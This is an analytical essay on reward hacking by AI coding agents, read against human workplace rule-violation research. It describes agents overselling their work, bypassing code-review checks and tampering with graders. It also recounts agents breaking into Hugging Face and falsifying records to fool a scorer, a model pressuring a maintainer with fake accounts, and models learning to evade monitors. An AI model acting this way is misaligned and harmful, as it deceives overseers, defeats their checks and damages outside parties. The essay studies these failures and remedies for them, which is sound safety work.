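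Overselling doesn't require intent, so it includes careless errors as well as knowing misstatements. Monitor evasion is closer to a violation in the human sense, because there has to be a check that applies to the work. Under the judging rules, a bypass still counts if the agent tells the user about it or argues that it was safe. But the rules don't require proof that the agent knew about the check, so the 14.7% probably includes some errors too.

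The severe figures deserve more trust than the totals because the second model reviewed only the severe verdicts. Transluce also compared the judge's verdicts with hand labels for a small set of sessions, but doesn't report how often they agreed. Opus 4.6 was the agent in 78% of the public sessions judged for overselling, so the totals mostly describe that model. Opus 4.7 oversold in only 17.4% of its 46 sessions, but that is a small sample, and people used different models for different jobs.

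Transluce doesn't explain the large gap between the two collections. The staff may have supervised their agents more closely, given them different work, or imposed fewer checks that an agent could evade. The last possibility matters because one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion in the public sessions, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review, which gave agents more chances to break one.

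### Looking up the fix

The coding-tool company Cursor found a different shortcut when it audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software bugs that programmers have since fixed. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports that, in 63% of the successful runs, an AI auditor judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out. The agent usually found the fix on the public web. In 9% of all runs, it searched the project's stored history for the later change that fixed the bug.

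Cursor then hid the history and blocked most internet access, and the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If 63% of its successes were retrievals, as in the audit, it had looked up the repair for about 55 of every 100 problems, but it solved only about 14 fewer under the restrictions. This suggests it could have solved around three-quarters of those 55 anyway, by reasoning or perhaps by remembering the repair from training. Taking a shortcut on jobs one could do properly is a sign of a routine violation rather than a situational one.

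But most of these lookups were probably not violations. Jain mentions no instruction against them, and a programmer who finds an existing repair would normally use it. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the problem "solution contamination" and notes that an agent fixing a new bug would have no existing fix to look up. The agents may have been following good working practice that spoiled the measurement in this setting. A few runs are harder to defend. In one, the agent obtained the hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they expected into its code.

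The results also differ in one respect from what we would expect of a reflex. On a related benchmark, hiding the repairs lowered Opus 4.8's score by between 3.8 and 5.2 points at its three lower settings for reasoning effort, but by 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. Extra reasoning seems to have led the model to look up the repairs more often, though longer runs also give an agent more time to come across the answer. Agents also tried to hack more often when told to keep working without stopping.

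Cursor has a commercial interest in these findings because it competes with other vendors of coding agents and recommends its own private benchmark as less vulnerable. But its own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, the largest drop in the study, and Cursor is unlikely to have invented a result that reflects badly on its own product.

### More recent audits

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) measures overselling without judging what the agent meant. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, gives agents a set of files to review and compares each final report with the log of files the agent opened. The paper tested eight proprietary models, running in their makers' own tools, and four open ones. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report either falsely claimed a complete review or failed to disclose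 the gap, so about 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read everything.

These jobs are staged, but reviewing files is ordinary work. The omission is easy to verify from the log, though you can't tell from it whether an agent forgot a file or knowingly skipped it. The results, from September 2026, also suggest that overselling was still happening five months into Greenblatt's forecast. They don't refute the forecast, because the tasks differ from his and the year still has months left.

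Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, returns to the SWE-chat sessions to examine false reports that agents later admitted. Overstated success was the most common kind. Dealing with a false report took the user 4.3 more messages on average, and nearly 13 minutes of recorded response and execution time. Since every case ended in an admission, the sample can't show how often agents make false reports and never admit them.

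### Comparison with routine violations

People's routine violations are frequent, seem to carry little risk, and are accepted by others. The person may no longer feel that they are breaking a rule.

The conduct is frequent, but a rate per session is a poor measure of habit because many sessions contain no check to evade. A better measure would be how often an agent bypasses a check when it encounters one, which Transluce doesn't report.

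Agents also seem to treat the risk as low. In Transluce's transcripts, they call a bypass "pragmatic", especially for changes they consider minor. One agent, whose user had explicitly requested a multi-stage process, wrote that it was "tempted to skip the full ceremony", acknowledged that it should follow the process, and then skipped it because the fix was small. Agents often dismissed failing tests as old problems unrelated to their changes, and rarely checked whether they were. A commenter on Greenblatt's post complained that this happens several times a week. Technicians who skip a check may reason similarly. But an agent could have written its justification after settling on the shortcut, and it doesn't risk injury or dismissal as a technician does.

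Acceptance by others is harder to establish. One user in the Transluce study kept requesting changes from an agent that repeatedly overrode the main branch's protections, which looks like tacit consent. Greenblatt reports that agents continuing a project typically don't mention earlier agents' cheating, much as a new worker might go along with a crew's shortcuts. But he thinks misleading write-ups partly explain their silence, and agents that were misled about the cheating haven't accepted it. Zhang found that users expressed dissatisfaction more often in sessions with false reports, which suggests that those who found out were often unhappy.

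No outside observer can tell whether an agent has any sense of breaking a rule. The agent that skipped the multi-stage process was plainly aware of the rule. The best candidate for an automatic violation is a milder case in Transluce's judging rules. A user asked an agent to submit some changes for review in a project that ran automatic checks on changes. The first time the agent tried to save its work to the project's history, it included an option that turns such checks off. No check had failed, and the agent's reasoning never mentioned the checks. The rules describe the option as reading like "boilerplate habit" and rate the case as not severe.

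That rating makes the severe cases a misleading guide to habitual behavior. The judge is more likely to rate a case as severe when there is written evidence that the agent knew what it was doing, so unthinking shortcuts mostly end up in the larger, milder group. That group also contains honest errors, and nobody has separated them from the shortcuts.

A reminder immediately before the command would help, but researchers would need a working copy of the user's project to try it, and Transluce often had only the transcript. The model's developer could also look for the habit's origin by checking whether attempts that used the option had earned higher rewards in training.

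## Investigations of two serious incidents

The shortcuts that users see in everyday coding mostly waste their time. A more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were trying to pass a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit flaws in software.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and transcripts of what each agent wrote and did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the Redwood Research scientist who described apparent-success-seeking. The three spent six days at OpenAI.

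### How a test led to a break-in

The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a "flag", data that proves the agent got in. The instructions prohibited every other route and stated that an agent using one would fail. But the benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be completed through the specified flaw. They hadn't meant to set impossible tasks, but it is often hard to know whether a flaw can be exploited.

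OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, noticed traces of other agents in a shared internal system and worked out how to leave messages there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

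Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it for a perfect score, but they held off because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, although as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's scorer did not include one.

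Some agents tried to substitute easier targets, while others tried to falsify the records of their own actions or interfere with the scoring. All of this would be easier if they knew how the scorer worked, so they hoped to find clues in records of other runs stored at Hugging Face. On July 10, one agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, after an agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents joined, and they reached private databases and code. The attack faded on July 12, when many agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

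Like the Chernobyl operators' shutdowns, the attack was a "misvention" in Reason's sense. The agents' false belief about the scorer helps explain why they went so far, but it doesn't make the attack an error, because they were not mistaken about what the rules allowed.

### What the agents wrote about joining

Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers to search between 10 and 30 transcripts for agents that honestly mistook the attack on Hugging Face for an intended part of their task. They found none. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Workers who break rules also give both of these reasons.

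The investigators also had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
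| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Get the target software reset | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scorer in about 60 of them, and to find solutions or records in about 30. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications in detail, so the order of the motives is more reliable than the exact counts.

Helping peers seems to have mattered more than its place in the table suggests. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs but would help the rest learn about the scorer.

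One agent noticed that another had probably uploaded harmful material to Hugging Face, judged this to be malicious, and declined to take part. Very few agents reached that conclusion, though the others had much the same evidence.

Other agents set themselves narrower limits, which bore little relation to how much harm an act would do. One went on using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, because it saw a serious ethical risk. Another wanted to email a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and first asked the message board for consent. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Apparently, this was the same agent that had found the exposed credentials and then the first way to read Hugging Face's files.

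No agent alerted a human. A search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and some saw no easy way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

### Which kind of violation it was

The attack looks situational because the agents could not complete their tasks within the rules, as with the impossible coding tasks in ImpossibleBench. That explains why they began looking for other ways to complete them. It explains the later stages less well, because by then the agents had the flag and lacked only a way to make it look honestly earned. A railway shunter, by contrast, was finished once he had coupled the wagons. To find out how much the impossible tasks contributed, OpenAI would have to give the same agents solvable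 tasks and leave the message board within reach.

The agents' shared norms suggest a routine violation. Newcomers often took up a role in the group with little deliberation, much as construction workers seem to pick up shortcuts from their crew. The group also had its own rules about who owned shared equipment, when others had to wait and who could veto a plan. Agents often followed these rules carefully while ignoring OpenAI's.

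But a routine violation takes time to become the normal way of working, and this group was less than three days old when most of its members joined the attack. The underlying tendency may be older. According to a presentation by OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. OpenAI erased one such board on July 6, and within two days new agents had built others. At least one of the builders didn't know that any earlier board existed. This pattern could come from a habit formed in training, or from capable agents repeatedly encountering the same opportunity.

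The number of participants is also weaker evidence of peer pressure than it would be with people, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model and hundreds of them could have reached the same decision independently. Participation jumped after one agent posted its discovery, but the discovery also made the attack much more promising. The others could have joined for that reason or because they were following the agent's example.

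The best-supported explanation is that the agents were pursuing the score, which makes the attack an optimizing violation in the wide sense. Their interest in Hugging Face also depended on how useful it was. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym targets. When the agents it sent to check found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although an agent that wanted to damage Hugging Face would have had good reason to continue.

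The volunteers are harder to explain as score-seekers, since they put their own scores at risk. Many had already seen a flag they were not supposed to have and expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. One with a large budget left reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed to end its run early for the group. Another reasoned the same way but backed out, because its experiment might have kept it from passing. Training may also help explain why the volunteers accepted assignments from strangers, since one researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain settings.

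Two features go beyond ordinary corner-cutting. One is the harm to Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. A technician who skips an electrical isolation creates a risk but usually expects no harm to result. The break-in itself harmed the company, whether or not anyone misused the data, and the agents intended it as their way of getting information.

The other is deception. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying their own records. About 7% falsified some entries, though the investigators found only small tests of this. The agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer. They showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, where anyone at OpenAI could have read their plan, and they rarely wrote about hiding from people. They were less open with Hugging Face, where some gave malicious submissions bland, misleading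 descriptions.

An employee who forged inspection records and broke into another firm to learn how the inspectors worked would be guilty of fraud and burglary, and no safety manager would consider coaching an adequate response. The agents' actions still aren't sabotage in Reason's sense, because nothing in the transcripts suggests that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face. They were pursuing a score and were willing to harm an outsider to get it.

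### What the investigators could not examine

The investigation covered June 26 to July 13. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to exclude the earlier incidents in training and the question of how the behavior arose, although this is the information most needed to judge whether the behavior was a habit. They also excluded a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

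OpenAI selected and supplied the data, and could redact anything that was not public. It limited the published report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the report's quotations are paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they could not run the internal model, so they could not repeat the same situation while changing one condition at a time. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also disclose that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgments in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

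The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. This was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and it made errors that the investigators missed for some time. They found no sign that it lied to them, but they can't rule it out. They also found no plot by agents to deceive people, but a sympathetic or careless reader could have missed one. The evidence that agents knew they were out of bounds is firmer because it includes the agents' own words.

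### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real

Two weeks after Hugging Face shut the agents out, the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving one of its tests. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. The test deliberately allowed internet access, and the developer's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it.

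The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says it caused no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty". According to the news site The Record, UK AISI said its own choices in designing the test had enabled the conduct "to some degree".

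During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, the attack began with an error. The institute's first technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, left it uncertain how far the model recognized that its targets were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this directly. They recreated the moment before the model submitted its code, with a simulator in place of the internet. The model was working from a summary of its earlier progress, to which they added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue in some runs and asked it about the target in others.

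With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behavior did not change. With all 16 additions, it still attacked or prepared to attack in each of 25 runs. Ignorance can't explain this, because the model could draw the right conclusion from the same summary when asked.

The model continued the attack much less often, in only 3 of 25 runs, when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues are understandably concerned about those 3 runs, but the other 22 help explain the model's behavior. Mythos 5 usually obeyed an explicit ban on the attack, yet facts from which it could easily have inferred such a ban had no effect. A rigid habit or a determined effort to do damage should have survived the ban more often. However, such a blunt warning may have made the model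 suspect that its conduct was being tested.

The model's arguments that the maintainer was fake were often poor. The most common one treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the institute had planted the project, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary carelessness should have produced some mistakes in the other direction. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favored conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they say their evidence for this cause is indirect.

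From the transcript alone, this kind of reasoning looks like honest error, but an honest error should disappear when someone corrects the false belief. Four other incidents with Claude models are easier to excuse because the models had been given their false belief. As Anthropic explains in a separate assessment, their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

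It is less clear whether Mythos 5 was thinking about the harm while it was attacking. Across the models in these replays, 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may have known that the attack was harmful, in that it would have said so if asked, but never considered it during the run. Six of the seven models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct when the researchers asked whether a real person would be harmed, but only three, including Mythos 5, showed one when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real.

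Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model usually stated that the results it saw were fabricated. When Mythos 5 held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. Claude Opus 5 and later Claude models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer, and mostly cited scope or harm as reasons for holding back. They were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement.

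### Harm that an agent foresees but does not seek

A violator who does not intend harm may prefer that nobody be hurt, or may simply not be acting in order to hurt somebody. In a workplace, both are usually true. A technician who skips isolating a machine to save time will normally stop if he learns that a colleague has her hands in it. Mythos 5 had no apparent wish to hurt the maintainer, but it continued after learning that the maintainer was real.

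One answer is that "no intention to harm" is still useful because it identifies what the behavior depends on. The coordinating agent seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack stopped looking useful, and Mythos 5 mostly obeyed an explicit ban. One would not expect either from a saboteur. Reason's category has also always included people who accept a danger to others. A driver doing 100 miles an hour knows he could kill someone, but he is still a violator rather than a murderer. An investigator who called these agents saboteurs might spend months looking for a hostile aim without removing the impossible tasks.

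The opposite answer is that the phrase is more reassuring than these agents' behavior warrants. Ordinary violators hold back because they count harm against a shortcut. If an agent gives harm no weight, the damage it will do depends only on what the task rewards and which obstacles are in the way. The speeding driver is also a poor comparison, because he can arrive early without hurting anyone. The agents at Hugging Face had to break in to get what they wanted, and Mythos 5's plan required deceiving the maintainer. On this view, such agents need to be restricted like hostile insiders, as they would be under Google DeepMind's scheme.

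The first answer better explains why the agent acted, but the second is more convincing about how far to trust such an agent. Asking whether the agent intended harm, yes or no, does not separate these two issues. It is more informative to ask how the agent's behavior changes as the harm becomes clearer. Mythos 5's behavior did not change, which looks like indifference. But it was already attacking in every run, so the experiment could not have detected a preference for real victims.

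Offering a second, harmless way to get the same flag would distinguish indifference from both ordinary corner-cutting and sabotage, if the harmless route were somewhat harder in some runs and easier in others. A corner-cutter who cared about other people would take the harmless route even when it was harder, while an indifferent agent would take whichever route was easier.

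## Evidence on which remedies work

If reward hacking resembles rule-breaking at work, it should respond to the same remedies. Hudson and colleagues rank workplace remedies in two divisions:

| Division I: recommended | Division II: less effective |
|---|---|
| Supervisors who coach people, plan their work and set an example | Selecting people who are unlikely to break rules |
| Analyzing the causes of past violations | Training people about risks and consequences |
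| Looking for conditions that make violations likely | Watching more closely for violations |
| Structured discussions that end in agreed actions | Encouraging people to report violations |
| Better procedures | Paying for compliance or punishing violations |
| Varying the procedures as circumstances demand | |

The first division deals mainly with causes outside the individual, such as poor planning and procedures that people can't follow. Hudson and colleagues prefer to look for risky conditions rather than analyze past violations, because violations are too uncommon to reveal every problem in advance. They warn that managers who rewrite a procedure after an accident almost always make it more complicated.

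The remedies in the second division can backfire. Compliant workers also follow bad procedures, and studies of the American nuclear industry found that this caused most procedural problems. One procedure told staff to "open and close the valve" to check that it worked. People often left it closed, though the writer meant them to reopen it. Training can make workers feel skilled enough to manage without the rules. Detection and reporting strain relations unless people trust that they won't be blamed. Incentives are never very effective on their own.

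This ranking is based on field studies of what predicts violations. Hudson and colleagues don't describe a trial comparing the remedies. A factor can also predict behavior well but be hard to change.

"Training" and "incentives" also mean something different for a model. A safety course gives a worker information and leaves him to decide what to do with it, while training a model changes what it tends to do. A bonus for compliance is added to a worker's existing job, but the reward in reinforcement learning shaped the model's behavior in the first place, so changing it is closer to redesigning the job, which Hudson and colleagues would favor.

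### Repairing tasks and graders

For a model, the equivalent of a better procedure is a task in which only real work earns a high score. The Qwen team at Alibaba tried to create such tasks while training a coding model on real software bugs. A project's stored history can contain the later fix, so the team removed the links, branches and tags that led to it.

According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), that fix was enough only until the model became more capable and found new routes to the answer, such as reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading another copy. The team then blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent what it was not allowed to do. They couldn't cut off the internet entirely because agents need it to install software and read documentation.

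The team trained the model with and without this block. Without it, the model learned to retrieve the known repairs. After inspecting records of the model's work from training with the block, the team concluded that they had "effectively eliminated" the hacking. The average attempt also grew from 50 turns to 130, which is consistent with the model doing more of the work itself.

This is good evidence that closing a shortcut can work, but the team reports no hacking rates, and an inspector can miss a hack. We also can't tell whether the block or the accompanying message made the difference. The block could even cause situational violations, as growing rulebooks did among the railway shunters, because an agent that needs a package available only from a GitHub repository can't download it in the usual way.

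Other developers have had to make similar repairs. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that copied finished code from leftover build files and from a second copy of the project. Its developers removed these copies and restored the protected tests before scoring, but don't report how much the hacking fell.

Some tasks need repair because an honest agent could not reasonably pass them. *The Verification Horizon*, also by the Qwen team, describes instructions that were only a few words long or referred to private discussions the agent couldn't read. Some tests required the agent to reproduce a spelling mistake. The team built an AI judge to find tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match them. Tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a developer shouldn't assume every unsolved task is merely difficult.

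Training on the filtered tasks improved performance on two benchmarks and left it about the same on a third. The team doesn't report whether the filter reduced hacking. The filter should help with situational violations, since it removes tasks with no honest way to succeed, but this is a prediction.

A grader can also check the result more directly. When the Qwen team trained models to build web pages, graders that looked at the code and still images gave higher scores to longer code, and the models padded their work. The team then used a grader that clicked through the page in a browser and judged the recordings. Training with this grader gave better results without the padding.

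### Attempts that continue after the payoff has gone

Repairing a grader does not necessarily stop an agent from trying to cheat. *The Verification Horizon* examined a model's attempts after several known loopholes were closed. The model passed about 60% of tasks overall.

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate in those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
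| Tampering with the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The first three behaviors remained common although they were associated with worse results. Habit could explain this, since habits can persist after the reward stops. But the model may have used these shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, where pass rates would be low even if the shortcuts helped. Retrieving a finished solution was rarer but still seemed to improve results.

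*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of agents on very long programming jobs, is a clearer example. Agents attempted an exploit on 15 of the 20 tasks that its developers audited, but no exploit earned a reward. The attempts used 5% to 45% as much text as honest work on the same task, so they fit Reason's path of least effort better than the longer rule-breaking runs in *BABA-Bench*.

*SWE-Marathon* is a test, so the failed attempts could not change the model. In training, hacks that stop earning rewards should become less common as honest work earns more. A sound grader makes a test score trustworthy, but the developer still has a model that tries to cheat, and the model's next user may have a weaker grader.

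### Penalizing detected hacks

The Qwen team penalized the remaining shortcuts. A monitor checked each attempt for suspicious actions, such as opening the page that contained the original repair, and lowered the reward when it found one. An AI reviewer regularly looked for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table shows average results on three benchmarks. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

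| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that triggered the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by nearly eight points, but apparently honest successes rose by about 20. A developer who looked only at the total would have preferred the model that cheated more. Without the monitor, apparently honest performance fell sharply late in training.

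These figures probably make the remedy look somewhat better than it is, because the same monitor both shaped the training and classified successes as honest. Any hack it missed was therefore counted as an honest success in the third row. In the toy model of selective punishment, a falling detection rate can hide a growing problem. The regular reviews reduce this risk, but the team argues that developers must keep improving their graders as models become more capable.

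Penalizing a model for suspicious written reasoning can also teach it to hide that reasoning and continue hacking, according to Rogero's account of a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues.

Later work suggests that penalties on the finished answer have a similar weakness that developers can reduce. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model to write code, answer medical questions and write short biographies. Each task contained a flaw that rewarded hacking. In the coding task, simple penalties failed in most runs because the model learned to produce hacks that the monitor missed.

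A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random mistakes, and these did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Random mistakes leave no pattern for the model to exploit. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, honest attempts received an average reward of about 1.25, compared with about 0.8 for hacks.

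Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but put more pressure on the model to evade the monitor. Under the harshest combination, 40% of runs deteriorated until the model gave only wrong answers. For one type of monitor, discarding suspicious attempts instead of penalizing them led to less evasion.

Easier tasks reduced hacking even without a monitor. The model learned to hack in every run on the hardest set of coding problems but in 60% of runs on the easiest. This agrees with the workplace advice to give people jobs they can do within the rules, and with the toy model, in which honest work competes better with hacking when it succeeds more often.

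Using these lessons, Wong and colleagues reduced the medical model's tendency to agree with patients' wrong suggestions to the level of a model trained without the flaw. The biography task was harder, and one type of monitor left most of the invented facts in place. They emphasize that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

Penalties in training also work differently from punishment at work. The threat of dismissal deters a technician only if he thinks he might be caught, so he may return to the shortcut when his supervisor leaves. Models can also respond to the chance of being caught, as the purchasing assistants did when they learned that audits were unlikely. But a training penalty changes the model whether or not it knows about the monitor, and the change can last after the monitor is removed.

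Hudson's doubts about punishment therefore don't settle whether training penalties work. A penalty can remove a tendency that a threat would only suppress. It can also ingrain evasion in the model, which may then be unable to report the change.

### Teaching rules, reasons and values

The simplest alternative is to tell the model not to hack, but METR's comparison of prompts had already shown that this can have little effect. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports similar results during training, where prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but didn't prevent it. When questioned after training, one model still recognized the tricks as reward hacks but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking. More information about the rule probably wouldn't have helped that model.

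Explaining why a rule matters may work better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests, and still did so in 15% after training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations.

The researchers then produced new examples using extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed those instructions before training. In these examples, the assistant still resisted temptation but more often explained why. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%.

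In a third set of examples, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This set reduced misconduct to about 1%, matching a set of temptation examples 28 times as large. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

This result resembles Hudson's finding that offshore workers with strong personal norms broke fewer rules. Kutasov and colleagues provide better evidence of cause, because they changed what the model had learned and then measured its behavior, whereas the offshore survey only found that values and compliance were correlated. But blackmail in a fictional dilemma is very different from editing a test, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to hack in training that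 encourages it.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught an open model, gpt-oss-20b, a constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded hacking. Without the constitution, the same training raised the model's hacking rate on impossible programming puzzles from 3% to 38%. Models taught the constitution also learned to hack. Continuing to reward answers that followed the constitution during this training did not reduce the hacking.

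Giving reasons for the rules made little difference either. Models whose constitution derived the rules from a broader value hacked about as much as models whose constitution merely assigned them. This is limited evidence about moral reasons, because the broader value was loyalty to American interests, which is an unusual reason not to cheat on a test. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution.

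Some of the good character survived the training. On short writing and coding tasks unlike those in the training, the models with a constitution hacked about half as often as the original model did after the same training. But on repairs to real projects, monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks, apparently because these models hacked on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as math problems. The models with a constitution argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the model without one. One of them called a shiv "just a small weapon". Mythos 5's poor arguments that its target was simulated had much the same effect. A model that values its rules may look for an exception when training rewards breaking them.

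The offshore workers showed a similar pattern. Most had good intentions, but many broke rules anyway because of how their work was arranged. In both cases, values seem to help most when they do not conflict with the job or the reward.

That may also explain why researchers disagree about whether such training lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of documents about Claude's constitution survived reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests. Training on documents about well-behaved AI also made little difference to those tests. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities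 update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic had published the more encouraging results seven months earlier.

### Redirecting the motive

Another approach accepts that some hacking will earn rewards and tries to control what the model learns from it. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* compares this to a dam's spillway, which gives excess water a safe way out.

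Before reinforcement learning, developers would give the model a simple desire to score well on its current task. If the model then hacked, training would ideally strengthen that desire instead of a more dangerous one, such as a desire for power. When people later used the model, the developers would promise it the highest score whatever it did. The model would then have nothing to gain by hacking, so its other motives could take over. A student who cheats to get good grades might stop if the teacher guaranteed an A.

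A spillway resembles inoculation prompting in some ways, but it would shape the model's motives before the training starts. Redwood Research suggests using both.

The promised score is a practical version of outcome devaluation, so it is unlikely to stop an agent that edits tests out of habit. Redwood Research acknowledges that it would fail for such reflexive hacks, but expects them to be easier to notice and train away.

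It also suggests occasionally reversing the reward during training, and telling the model when this happens, so that the model learns to pay attention to what each task rewards. If this worked, it would turn a routine violator into an optimizing one. The model's hacking would be easier to switch off, but the model might also plan better in unfamiliar situations. Redwood Research worries that this could make it a more capable schemer than a model that acts on reflexes.

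Another objection is that the desire for a score might crowd out better motives, leaving the model with no good ones to act on once it is satisfied. Later attempts to teach it good values could fail because it would behave well only for the score. It might also stop working hard if it had learned its skills in order to score well. Finally, the model would have to believe the promise, which may be hard because developers often test models with false stories. To address this, Redwood Research proposes reserving part of the instructions for statements that are always true.

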